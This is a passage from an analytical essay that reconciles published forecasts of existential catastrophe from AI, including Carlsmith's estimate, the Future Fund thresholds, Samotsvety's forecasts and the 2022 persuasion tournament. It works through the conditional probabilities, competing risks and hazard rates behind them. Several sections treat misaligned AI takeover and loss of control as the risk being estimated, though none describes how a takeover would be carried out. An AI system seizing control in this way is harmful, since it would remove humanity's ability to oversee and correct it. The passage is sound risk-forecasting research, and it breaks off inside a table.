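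Some considerations point the other way. AI that arrives soon will probably resemble the systems that researchers can already study, and Carlsmith notes that timelines affect how much evidence present-day systems provide about future risks. In his review, Wallace suspects that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with knowing how to build APS systems, in which case much of the preparation would be done by the time they arrived, whatever the year. But if developers build APS systems by scaling up systems they don't understand, Wallace's 30% for premise 3 would be too low.

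New estimates of the risk given early arrival would be better than reusing premises from 2021. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, assuming AI capabilities progress rapidly by 2030. This is close to Carlsmith's 8%, but "catastrophe" here means that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. This definition excludes a loss of control without bloodshed, which is central to Carlsmith's argument, and includes disasters from which humanity would recover.

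## The Future Fund's question: putting a date on a risk given AGI by 2070

Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophes that happen by 2070. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, asked about the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, with no deadline for the catastrophe. It offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its forecasts. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, published three probabilities for entrants to challenge.

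| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | Prize thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe through loss of control of AGI, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% and 35% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% and 45% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30%, with no upper threshold |

The numbers were Beckstead's own, not necessarily his colleagues'. He meant them as betting odds at which he would be roughly indifferent between the two sides. Moving one of them to a threshold would earn $500,000, and the largest prizes were for moving the 15% or the 20% below 3% or above 75%.

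FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and Beckstead warned entrants that they would probably never receive any money. Open Philanthropy (2022) promised a contest of its own so that their effort would not go to waste. Open Philanthropy (2023) then asked for the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control given AGI by 2070, again with no date for the catastrophe. Samotsvety also answered the Future Fund's version.

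Beckstead defined AGI as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transforms the world about as profoundly as such AI would. AI that causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential automatically counts as AGI. The last term of the linking formula, the risk from AI below the threshold, is therefore zero, and that risk is included in the risk given AGI instead. Suppose a forecaster gives a 37% chance to AGI in the economic sense by 2070, with a 12% risk of losing control of it, and a further 2% chance to a catastrophic loss of control of some weaker system by then. Under Beckstead's definition, the chance of AGI by 2070 is 39%, and the risk given AGI is (4.4% + 2%) ÷ 39%, or 16.5%.

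### From 15% to 5.8%

Turning the 15% into an unconditional figure requires the probability of AGI by 2070, which Beckstead did not give. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, wanted to list his view beside other people's forecasts, and assumed that the probability of AGI rises linearly from 2043 to 2100. That interval is 57 years long, and 27 of them have passed by the start of 2070:

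P(AGI by 2070) = 20% + (60% − 20%) × 27/57 = 38.9%

P(AGI by 2070, followed by catastrophe) = 38.9% × 15% = 5.8%

Both results match Hadshar's workings. (Counting to the end of 2070 instead gives 5.9%.)

With the prize thresholds of 7% and 35% in place of the 15%, the same method gives 2.7% and 13.6%. Hadshar lists 1.4% for the lower threshold, about half as much, because that figure combines the lower risk given AGI with lower chances of AGI. The calculation uses a 10% chance of AGI by 2043 and a 30% chance by 2100, which gives 19.5% by 2070, and 7% of that is 1.4%. The upper end has no matching figure because the Future Fund set no upper threshold for AGI by 2100.

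Beckstead described a probability density that slopes down between 2022 and 2100, ending at about half its starting height, with a long tail afterwards. If 60% of the probability lies under that slope, 19.6% falls before 2043, which is consistent with his 20%, and 41.5% falls by 2070.

The next table compares this slope with the straight line and with two other curves that pass through Beckstead's 20% and 60%. One has a constant yearly chance of AGI from 2043, given that it has not yet arrived. The other is a log-normal distribution that starts in September 2022. The last two rows are the extremes, in which no AGI arrives between 2043 and 2070 or between 2070 and 2100, respectively. Apart from the 5.8%, neither Beckstead nor Hadshar gives any of these totals.

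| Path of the probability of AGI | AGI by 2070 | Total with 7% risk | Total with 15% risk | Total with 35% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 38.9% | 2.7% | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| Beckstead's slope | 41.5% | 2.9% | 6.2% | 14.5% |
| Constant yearly chance | 42.4% | 3.0% | 6.4% | 14.8% |
| Log-normal | 44.1% | 3.1% | 6.6% | 15.4% |
| Nothing between 2043 and 2070 | 20% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| Nothing between 2070 and 2100 | 60% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 21.0% |

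With the risk at 15%, the smooth curves all give results within one percentage point of each other. Hadshar's assumption is slightly low, but this has little effect, and the fivefold gap between the two risk thresholds matters far more. Using a newer timeline also matters more than the shape of the curve. The median expert's forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey implies a chance of about 63% by 2070, which is higher than any path through Beckstead's two points allows. Multiplying that by the 15% risk gives about 9%.

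The Open Philanthropy contest judges' probabilities ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070. Without a figure for AGI by 2100, a reader has to extrapolate from 2043 to 2070 rather than interpolate. If the yearly chance of AGI stays constant from 2023, the 10% becomes 22% by 2070 and the 45% becomes 75%. Combining the two low figures gives a 1.1% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe, and combining the two high ones gives 38%. Open Philanthropy published only the ranges, so it may be that no judge held either pair.

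### What the 5.8% leaves out

Hadshar labels the 5.8% "2070" and puts it next to Carlsmith's 5%, which is also dated 2070. But the 5.8% includes any catastrophe that follows an AGI arriving by 2070, even one in 2150, so the two figures aren't estimates of the same thing.

Beckstead and Carlsmith also reach similar totals differently, with Beckstead's higher risk nearly offsetting his lower chance of arrival. Beckstead thought Carlsmith's probabilities were reasonable but the final estimate perhaps somewhat low. Beckstead's 15% risk is nearly twice the 7.9% left after removing Carlsmith's arrival premise, though only Carlsmith's figure has a deadline. His 39% chance of AGI is well below Carlsmith's 65% chance of an APS system, which is a lower threshold.

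The 5.8% is therefore only an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe by 2070. If every catastrophe came ten years after AGI, only AGI that arrived by 2060 could lead to one by 2070. The straight line gives a 31.9% chance of arrival by 2060, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2070 to 4.8%. With a lag of twenty years, it is 3.7%.

A follow-up survey by the Forecasting Research Institute offers some evidence about the lag. The institute used the Future Fund's definition of AGI, told participants to assume AGI by 2070, and asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster answered 1% and 3%, and the median AI expert 6% and 7%. At face value, the superforecasters expected a third of the extinction risk up to 2200 to fall before 2100, and the experts expected six sevenths. Applying those shares to the 5.8% gives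 1.9% or 5.0% by 2100. Both are probably too low for Beckstead's question, because he also counts a permanent loss of humanity's potential, which could come long before extinction.

The 5.8% also excludes catastrophes from AGI that arrives after 2070. Beckstead gives a 21% chance that AGI arrives between 2070 and 2100. At the same 15% risk, this adds 3.2 percentage points, for a total of 9.0%. If later AGI is half as dangerous, it adds 1.6 points, for a total of 7.4%. The remaining 40% covers both AGI after 2100 and no AGI at all, which Beckstead did not separate. With a constant 15% risk, the total could be at most 15%, even if AGI were certain to arrive eventually.

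So the three published numbers are compatible with a 4% risk by 2070 and a 12% risk over all time. The 5.8% is a valid answer only to the narrower question of how much risk comes from AGI that arrives by 2070.

### Averaging over uncertain worlds

The other factor in the product, the 15%, is also uncertain. One entrant in the Future Fund's contest argued that accounting for this uncertainty cuts the risk to about 1.6%, which would have been low enough for the largest prize. The entrant, a health economist, surveyed 42 readers of online forums and a blog where people discuss AI risk. They gave a probability for each of Carlsmith's steps, but with no deadline and with catastrophes caused by deliberate misuse of AI separated out. Combining the answers to each question and multiplying the results gave 18.7%.

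The economist then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each world, a computer randomly picked one respondent's answer about incentives, another's about the difficulty of alignment (making an AI pursue what its developers intend), and so on through the list, then multiplied the answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to argue that the apparent absence of alien civilisations is no great surprise.

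Just over half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty had a risk of 50% or more. Low answers have so much influence because high ones cannot make up for them. Five answers of 60% multiply to 7.8%. If one drops to 10%, the product falls to 1.3%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 2.2%.

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across all the worlds. Calculating it means converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the 5,000 odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same probabilities is 9.65%. This falls between the 7% and 35% thresholds, so whether the result would have qualified for a prize depends on which mean is used.

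Readers of the entry objected that a probability averaged over possible worlds has to be the arithmetic mean. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 1% risk and one with a 49% risk. In 100 cases of each, there will on average be one catastrophe in the first hundred and 49 in the second, which is 50 in 200, or 25%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. A bet that wins $80 if the catastrophe happens and loses $20 otherwise is worth $5 on average, but someone who trusted the 9% would expect to lose $11 and turn it down. Since Beckstead asked for betting odds, the objection rules out the 1.6% as an answer to his question.

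The simulation's own output also shows that the total probability of catastrophe cannot be 1.6%. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated worlds, so these worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the total.

The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are different people's forecasts of one event, and it has done well in tests of how to combine forecasts. The survey's respondents are forecasters, but the economist treated the products as worlds that humanity might be living in and concluded that it probably lives in a safe one. If the products are treated that way, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean. In reply to the objection, the economist doubted there was a principled reason to prefer either mean and said that the spread of results mattered more than any average.

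That part of the argument still holds. A homeowner who puts the risk of an electrical fire at 10% a year might buy expensive insurance. If they learn that the risk is either 1% or 50%, depending on which electrician wired the house, they should first find out who the electrician was. If AI risk is like this, research that distinguishes safe worlds from dangerous ones is very valuable, even though the overall probability has not changed. However, the number of worlds that count as safe depends on a few very low answers. When the economist dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

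Picking each step's answer from a different respondent also lowers the estimate, whichever mean one uses. If one forecaster answers 10% at all six steps and another answers 99%, their own totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Choosing between their answers at random for each step gives an average total of 54.5% to the sixth power, or 2.6%. Mixing their answers assumes that someone who is wrong about one step is no more likely to be wrong about the next, but a pessimist's view of the world usually affects every answer. The economist checked for this by multiplying each respondent's answers separately.

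| | Each respondent's answers kept together | Answers mixed between respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

The arithmetic mean of the respondents' own totals is slightly above Beckstead's 15%. Multiplying by the straight line's 38.9% chance of AGI by 2070 turns 17.3% into 6.7%, 9.65% into 3.8% and 1.6% into 0.6%. The economist did not make this conversion. The same survey can therefore give estimates that differ tenfold without any disagreement about AI.

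Even with arithmetic means, multiplying the average chance of arrival by the average risk can give the wrong answer. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the fast one, AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2070 and a 20% risk of catastrophe if it does. In the slow one, the figures are 10% and 5%. The average chance of arrival is 40% and the average risk is 12.5%, which multiply to 5.0%. But the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe is 70% × 20% = 14% in the fast world and 0.5% in the slow one, which average to 7.25%. The correct risk given AGI by 2070 is 7.25% ÷ 40%, or 18.1%, because seven out of eight arrivals happen in the fast world, so its risk should get seven times the weight. Taking an equally weighted average of several people's estimates of risk given AGI ignores these weights.

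Another entry, dated 1 November 2022 in the EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), was by a specialist in modelling complex inferences, who warned of two errors in combining probabilities. The first is to multiply probabilities along a single chain, which assumes that each step has only one cause and that no two steps share a cause. The incentive to build AGI, for example, affects both whether anyone builds it and whether anyone deploys it. The second error is to make a single estimate without separating out the causes behind it. If AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible, and developers have an 80% chance of building it if it is, the probability that they build it is 24%. But if there is a 60% chance of a strong incentive, and developers who can build AGI do so 90% of the time with the incentive and 5% of the time without it, the probability falls to 30% × (60% × 90% + 40% × 5%),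 or 16.8%.

The entry's remedy was a Bayesian network, a map of propositions in which each one has a probability for every combination of its causes. The network put the chance of AGI at 31.6% by 2070 and 58.1% by 2100. Given that developers have built AGI by the date in question, it put the risk of a catastrophe by that date at 5.3% for 2070 and 11.2% for 2100. Multiplying the two probabilities for each date gives the network's unconditional risk, 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. This conversion is exact because the risk and the arrival of AGI use the same date, as in Carlsmith's estimate but not Beckstead's. However, the network calculates each year separately and does not track when AGI arrived, so it does not model a lag between arrival and catastrophe either.

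The network also provides a test of Hadshar's straight line. It gives AGI a 5.6% chance by 2043 and a 58.1% chance by 2100. A straight line between those estimates gives 30.5% for 2070, about one point below the network's own estimate for that year.

### When alignment might come first

The health economist returned with an entry to Open Philanthropy's contest, this time about the order of events. Multiplying Carlsmith's steps gives the probability that AI gets all the way to a catastrophe if nothing else ends the danger on the way. But researchers might solve alignment first, or a nuclear war might destroy humanity before AI can. The entry treats these outcomes as runners in a race, using dates and probabilities from the earlier survey, and runs it thousands of times:

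1. AI arrives in some year before 2070, which the computer draws at random from the respondents' answers.
2. After arrival, AI has to pass the remaining steps on the way to a catastrophe. The probability of passing each step is fixed at the average answer, and the time taken is another random draw. If AI passes them all, the result is a date for the catastrophe.
3. The computer draws a date for a complete solution to alignment. Respondents who gave no date count as saying "never".
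4. It also draws dates for other disasters. A permanent totalitarian regime can take over at any time from the start, while extinction from a cause such as an asteroid enters the race only after AI has arrived. (If it came earlier, AI would never arrive.) Deliberate use of AI to kill or subjugate humanity is a separate, one-off risk.
5. Whichever event comes first wins, and none of the others can then happen.

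The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8% without the race and 6.7% with it, a fall of just under a third. The probabilities of the steps stayed the same, so the fall comes entirely from the order of events.

About a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to be solved before the catastrophe, and the simulation gives their answers some weight. The median dates alone would not show the effect, because they put the catastrophe between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the survey asked, and the solution to alignment later, in 2060.

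In the terms of the linking formula, a solution to alignment is a competing risk. Let q be the probability that AI would eventually cause a catastrophe if nothing intervened, and g(s) the probability density of its happening s years after arrival. Let A(y) be the probability that alignment or another disaster has ended the race by year y. If these are independent, the risk for arrival in year t is

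r(t) = q × ∫₀^∞ g(s) × [1 − A(t + s)] ds

The later AI arrives, the larger A(t + s) becomes and the lower the risk. Suppose that researchers are certain to solve alignment in 2060 and that a catastrophe takes fifteen years from AI's arrival. AI that arrives in 2030 can cause a catastrophe in 2045, but AI that arrives in 2050 could not cause one until 2065, after alignment is solved. In the simulation, delaying AI's arrival from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. The economist estimated that each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, but doubted that the model was refined enough to support such a figure. McAleese's curve for superintelligence falls ten times as fast as that.

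The Bayesian network, by contrast, gives a higher risk for AGI in 2100 than in 2070, partly because its author expected the systems that run society to become more vulnerable and harder to understand. The race model depends just as heavily on the assumption that alignment research will progress at the same rate whether or not advanced AI exists. If researchers need access to the dangerous systems to make progress, delaying those systems also delays the solution, and most of the benefit of delay disappears.

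The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that eliminates the risk. The economist admitted that this was probably a poor description of progress. A partial solution might lower the risk without eliminating it, or might work only for the developers who choose to use it.

This adjustment may also double count the chance of solving alignment. The survey set no deadline, so respondents may have already allowed for somebody solving alignment in time when they gave a probability for each step. The economist tried to avoid this by including the chance that alignment turns out to be easy in the steps, and treating only alignment that takes long work as a competing event that could prevent catastrophe. But respondents had not necessarily divided the problem that way. If they hadn't, part of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% subtracts catastrophes they had already excluded. Cutting Beckstead's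 15% by a third would make the same mistake more plainly, because fair odds on a catastrophe already allow for everything that might prevent it.

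## Samotsvety's forecasts: the same people asked in both forms

Beckstead and Carlsmith answered different questions, so it is unclear how much of the gap between their estimates comes from the questions and how much from the people. In September 2022, eleven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety answered questions of both kinds. Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the group and one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, ran the survey. Two of the questions came from *My take on What We Owe the Future* (Lifland, 2022), his review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, and the other three came from the Future Fund.

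| Question | All eleven | Subgroup of five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring a catastrophe before it | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI in the next 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

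Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. If the published ranges cover all eleven people, putting the dropped answers back would raise the 25% to only 27% and the 38% to 42% (the 27% and 42% are not Lifland's figures). The ranges are very wide, and when a reader asked about them in the comments on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, Lifland replied that a narrow range on such a hard question might have suggested that the forecasters were copying each other.

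Before joining Samotsvety, the subgroup's members had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk unusually seriously. Their timelines are similar to the full group's, but their risk estimates are a little over half as high.

The full group's 38% is above the 35% at which the Future Fund would have paid a prize for changing Beckstead's mind. Samotsvety earned its reputation mostly on questions about politics and technology that resolve within a year, and that record is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100. But we can already check whether the five numbers are consistent.

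### Barring an earlier catastrophe

Forecasters had to set aside earlier catastrophes when answering the takeover and transformative AI questions, but not when answering the Future Fund's. This can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose that a pandemic has a 90% chance of wiping out humanity by 2035 and that, if it doesn't, AI has a 90% chance of doing so by 2050. The total risk is 99%, with 90 percentage points from the pandemic and 9 from AI. A forecaster with these views should give AI a 90% chance of wiping out humanity by 2050 "barring an earlier catastrophe", but a 9% chance without that condition.

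The pandemic here is a competing risk. If c is the probability that some other catastrophe comes first, the conversion is

all-in probability = probability barring an earlier catastrophe × (1 − c)

Samotsvety did not publish a value for c, but its forecasts imply one. If AGI and transformative AI are the same thing, c is about 10%, because 73% ÷ 81% is about 90%. The subgroup's 77% ÷ 86% gives almost the same result. Treating the two thresholds as equal seems reasonable, since Lifland gave 80% for each by 2100 with the proviso.

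Some forecasters must have had a higher c. One of them gave transformative AI a 99.5% chance assuming no earlier catastrophe, but the highest figure for AGI without that assumption was 80%. If both ranges cover everyone, that forecaster put the chance of an earlier catastrophe at 20% or more.

A 2023 update from eight Samotsvety forecasters (Samotsvety, 2023) supports values of this size. Two of the eight put the chance that AGI ever arrives at 80–90%, because some other catastrophe might permanently prevent it. One of these two gave AGI a 78% chance by 2100. If the chance that it ever arrives is taken as 85%, that forecaster's probability of AGI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe, would be 78% ÷ 85%, or about 92%. The other noted that the competing risks grow as advanced AI spreads, for example into the command of nuclear weapons. A forecaster who believes this can't treat c as a fixed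 background risk unrelated to AI.

Applying the 10% lowers the takeover forecast from 25% to 22.5%, and Lifland's own forecast of takeover by 2100 from 35% to 31.5%. The correction may be slightly too large, because APS systems would probably arrive before AGI, leaving less time for something else to go wrong first. The proviso also covers only the time before APS systems arrive, so the 25% should already allow for a nuclear war between their arrival and a takeover.

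"Barring" has two meanings, and the conversion depends on which one the forecaster meant. Suppose that transformative AI would arrive in either 2040 or 2120, with equal probability, if nothing stopped it. Other catastrophes have a 5% chance of happening by 2040 and a 20% chance by 2100. The all-in probability of arrival by 2100 is 50% × 95%, or 47.5%.

- A forecaster who imagines a world without other catastrophes answers 50%. Converting this to the all-in figure means multiplying by 95%, the chance of surviving until 2040.
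- A forecaster who considers only the futures in which no catastrophe happens to come first answers 54%. In half of all cases AI would come in 2040 and in half it would come too late, so c is the average of 5% and 20%, or 12.5%, and 47.5% ÷ 87.5% is 54%.

The second answer is higher because another catastrophe is less likely to come first in futures where AI arrives early. Lifland writes in his review that he assumed no other catastrophes "for simplicity", which sounds more like the first meaning. If c is around 10%, choosing one meaning over the other changes the result by a few percentage points at most.

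Events that only delay AI need separate treatment. Samotsvety's 2023 forecast of a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan. The group thought AGI by then was roughly 20% more likely without such a conflict, which would make the chance about 37% if the increase is relative. A conflict would delay AGI but not rule it out, so it would affect the forecast for 2100 much less.

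### Do the five numbers fit together?

A straight line between the survey's probabilities of AGI, 32% by the end of 2042 and 73% by the end of 2100, gives 52% by 2070, a date the survey didn't cover. Multiplying by the 38% risk of catastrophe given AGI gives a 20% probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and eventually leads to catastrophe. (A constant yearly chance of AGI after 2042 gives 56% and 21% instead.) The same calculation by Hadshar for Beckstead gave 5.8%. Most of the difference comes from the risk given AGI, which is two and a half times as high in Samotsvety's forecasts, while the chance of AGI by 2070 is only a third higher.

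For the risk to reach 25% by 2100, AGI arriving between 2071 and 2100 would have to add the remaining 5 percentage points. The chance that AGI arrives then is 73% − 52%, or 21%, so the risk if it does would have to be about 25%. That is plausible, since a later arrival leaves less time for a takeover before 2100.

However, the 20% and the 25% measure different things. The 38% covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, and Lifland said that catastrophes other than takeover made a noticeable difference to his answer. The 38% also has no deadline, so some of the 20% could fall after 2100. The 25% sets aside earlier catastrophes. The table corrects for these differences one at a time, using invented values for the share of catastrophes that are takeovers and the share that come after 2100. Samotsvety published none of these calculations.

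| Corrections made so far | From AGI by 2070 | Total needed by 2100 | Risk required for AGI in 2071–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 25% | 25% |
| Remove the proviso from the 25% | 19.7% | 22.5% | 13% |
| Also count only takeovers, assumed to be four fifths of catastrophes | 15.7% | 22.5% | 32% |
| Also assume that a tenth of those takeovers come after 2100 | 14.2% | 22.5% | 39% |

Four fifths of 38% is 30%, so the last two rows imply that AGI arriving late in the century would be at least as likely to take over by 2100 as AGI arriving earlier would be to take over at any time. Few forecasters believe that. But a small change to any input would remove this implication, and the inputs are averages over people who disagree widely. Lifland also trimmed each question separately, so the 38% and the 25% may come from different groups of nine people.

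The forecasts therefore pass the test, but the test is lenient. Before corrections, any takeover figure between 20% and 41% would have passed, because only a figure outside that range would have implied a risk below zero or above 100% for later arrivals.

Soon afterwards, in January 2023, Samotsvety updated its timelines, giving AGI a 63% chance by 2050 and an 81% chance by 2100. The group described its earlier forecasts as "a bit lower", but a straight line between the new figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 52% by late 2042, compared with 32% in the earlier survey. Part of the change may come from a new definition of AGI as a system that could pass for a well-informed human who could consult experts, in front of judges trying to expose it. Interpolating between the new figures gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2070. If the risk given AGI stays at 38%, this raises the total risk by about a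 third, from 20% to 27%.

### The newsletter that compared 25% with 38%

Van der Merwe and Stafforini summarised the survey on 13 September 2022 in *Future Matters*, a newsletter about humanity's long-term future. The issue originally concluded that takeover made up roughly two thirds of the group's overall AI risk, since 25% is about two thirds of 38%. Stafforini was one of the eleven forecasters, so even someone who has answered the questions can easily make this mistake.

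The 25% includes the chance that advanced AI never arrives by 2100, and the 38% assumes that it arrives by 2070. Lifland wrote in to point this out and proposed dividing the 25% by the chance of transformative AI first:

25% ÷ 81% = 31%

31% ÷ 38% = 82%

Future Matters now says "roughly four fifths", though it still prints the 38% and the 25% in one sentence.

Dividing by 81% is sounder than it may look, because both numbers have the "barring" proviso and it nearly cancels out. It would not have cancelled if Lifland had divided by the 73% for AGI. APS systems that fall short of transformative AI might still take over, but this probably makes little difference.

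The comparison with 38% is rougher. The 31% is the chance of a takeover by 2100 given arrival by 2100, so it includes AI that arrives in 2095 and has only five years to take over. The 38% excludes these late arrivals and has no deadline. On the straight-line timeline, 71% of the arrivals by 2100 come by 2070. If AI arriving after 2070 is half as likely to take over by 2100 as earlier AI is to take over at any time, the earlier AI must have a takeover risk of 36% to produce the 31% average. Takeover would then make up 95% of the risk, not 82%. So 82% is more likely to be too low than too high, unless later AI is more dangerous.

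A commenter on Lifland's review ran into a similar problem when converting MacAskill's estimates. MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover this century at 3%, and Lifland inferred from the same endnote that MacAskill gave transformative AI about a 33% chance by 2100. The commenter divided the first figure by the second to get 9%, then subtracted 2 points for risk between 2070 and 2100. The commenter meant the resulting 7% to be the risk given AGI by 2070, an estimate that would have put MacAskill in contention for a Future Fund prize.

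The subtraction removes late catastrophes from the numerator but leaves late arrivals in the denominator. Suppose that two ninths of takeovers follow arrivals after 2070, as the commenter's figures suggest, and, purely for illustration, that a third of arrivals come after 2070. The risk given arrival by 2070 would then be 2.3% ÷ 22%, or 10.6%. The correct figure can fall below 9% only if later arrivals are more dangerous than earlier ones.

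### Windows that start at arrival

Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who co-runs the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had asked Samotsvety to publish its takeover forecasts. In July 2023 he gave his own forecasts in both forms while answering readers' questions in *AMA* (Wildeford, 2023). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 28% within a hundred years, given "minimal menace" AI by the end of 2070. Minimal menace AI is AI that can cause an existential catastrophe on its own. He gave it a 5% chance of arriving before 2035, 20% before 2041, 50% before 2054 and 80% before 2400. These arrival figures allow for extinction, war or government policy delaying or preventing its arrival.

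His answer also included a separate list of what the world might look like at the end of 2100:

| World at the end of 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Broadly like 2023, with no explosive growth and no existential disaster | 73% |
| A rogue AI in control | 9% |
| Good for humans, but with some other moral disaster, such as mass abuse of digital minds | 6% |
| Aligned AI and a really great future | 5% |
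| A dictatorship that someone established by misusing AI | 4% |
| Humans extinct because of a rogue AI | 1% |
| Humans extinct for some other reason | 2% |

To compare the 28% with the 10% for rogue AI in this list, we have to account for the chance of arrival and the length of the window. Wildeford's dates imply a 52–56% chance of arrival by the end of 2070, depending on the curve between 2054 and 2400. Multiplying by 28% gives about a 15% chance that such AI arrives by then and leads to an existential catastrophe within a hundred years of arriving. For AI that arrives in 2070, that window runs until 2170.

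How much of the 15% should fall before 2100 depends on the hazard rate. If the danger is a transition risk that strikes soon after arrival, almost all of the 15% should fall before then. If it is a constant state risk, 28% per century is 0.33% a year, and applying that rate from each of Wildeford's arrival dates gives about 9% by 2100. The list has 10% for rogue AI, which fits a constant risk. But if the 28% also includes dictators who misuse AI, the comparable figure is 14%, which fits a transition risk. His wording, a catastrophe "that could be attributed to that AI system", leaves unclear whether such misuse is included.

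The rest of the list favours a lasting danger. Wildeford gave minimal menace AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2054, but gave only a 27% chance in total to worlds that don't look broadly like 2023. So at least 23 of the 50 percentage points must lead to a world that, nearly half a century later, contains AI capable of ending civilisation and still looks broadly like 2023. Such a world would face a state risk. Wildeford called the forecasts very tentative, so the match with the constant rate may be a coincidence.

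Shorter windows are much easier to convert. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete, at 20%. If the risk given arrival is r for a window of w years, whatever the arrival date, and F(T) is the probability of arrival by year T, the probability that a catastrophe happens within such a window and by year T lies between two bounds:

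r × F(T − w) ≤ P(catastrophe within the window and by T) ≤ r × F(T)

The lower bound counts only arrivals early enough for the whole window to have passed. The upper bound assumes that every catastrophe happens immediately.

Samotsvety's 2023 timeline gives 47% by 2040 (by linear interpolation) and 63% by 2050. Combined with Christiano's 20%, this puts the chance that most humans die in this way by 2050 between 9% and 13%. The calculation assumes that the 20% is conditional on someone building powerful AI, which the wording leaves unclear, and ignores the difference between AI that makes labour obsolete and AI that passes as human. For Wildeford's hundred-year window, the same rule gives a lower bound of zero for 2100, because no such AI existed in 2000.

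Mixing time windows also distorts estimates of how deadly a takeover would be. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks the 20% down into 11% from an AI takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars. It also gives a 22% chance of takeover, including 7 points for takeover by a later, smarter AI that the first systems build. Dividing 11% by 22% gives a minimum of 50% for the chance that a takeover kills most people, because the 11% counts only deaths within ten years of arrival and the 22% has no such limit. If later deaths added another 3 points, the chance would be 64%.

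The definition of catastrophe affects the probability more than the window does. Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years, more than twice the chance he gave that most people die.

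## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: three dates and the hazard rates they imply

Samotsvety's estimate of a 25% risk of takeover by 2100 doesn't show whether the group expected it in the 2030s or the 2090s. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much larger group, gave probabilities for three dates, and the differences between their answers show roughly when they expected the danger to come.

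The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on the various sources of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) credits both groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". (Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts but also lists answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two totals are probably swapped.) Participants forecast in four stages, first alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Prizes went to good written arguments as well as to good forecasts.

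The organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030 because waiting as late as 2100 to award prizes was impractical. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and scored well if those predictions were close. The hope is that people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at forecasting events. Hadshar reports some evidence for this over short periods and none yet over long ones. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, which may just reflect how much time they had spent talking to each other.

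The tournament had two main questions about AI. The first was about catastrophe, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The second was about extinction, defined as AI reducing the population below 5,000. Neither covers a loss of control in which most people survive, so even a forecaster who shares Carlsmith's or Ord's view of AI should give lower probabilities than they did.

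### The hazard in each interval

If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of catastrophe by years T₁ and T₂, the average yearly hazard between those years is

λ = ln[(1 − P₁) ÷ (1 − P₂)] ÷ (T₂ − T₁)

For example, the median AI expert put the probability of catastrophe at 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. The chance of avoiding it falls from 99.65% to 95% over twenty years, so the hazard rate is ln(0.9965 ÷ 0.95) ÷ 20, or 0.24% a year. The table applies the formula to the median forecasts, counting eight years from the tournament to 2030. It includes the superforecasters' forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe for comparison. Hadshar did not calculate these hazard rates.

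| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly hazard to 2030 | Yearly hazard 2030–2050 | Yearly hazard 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
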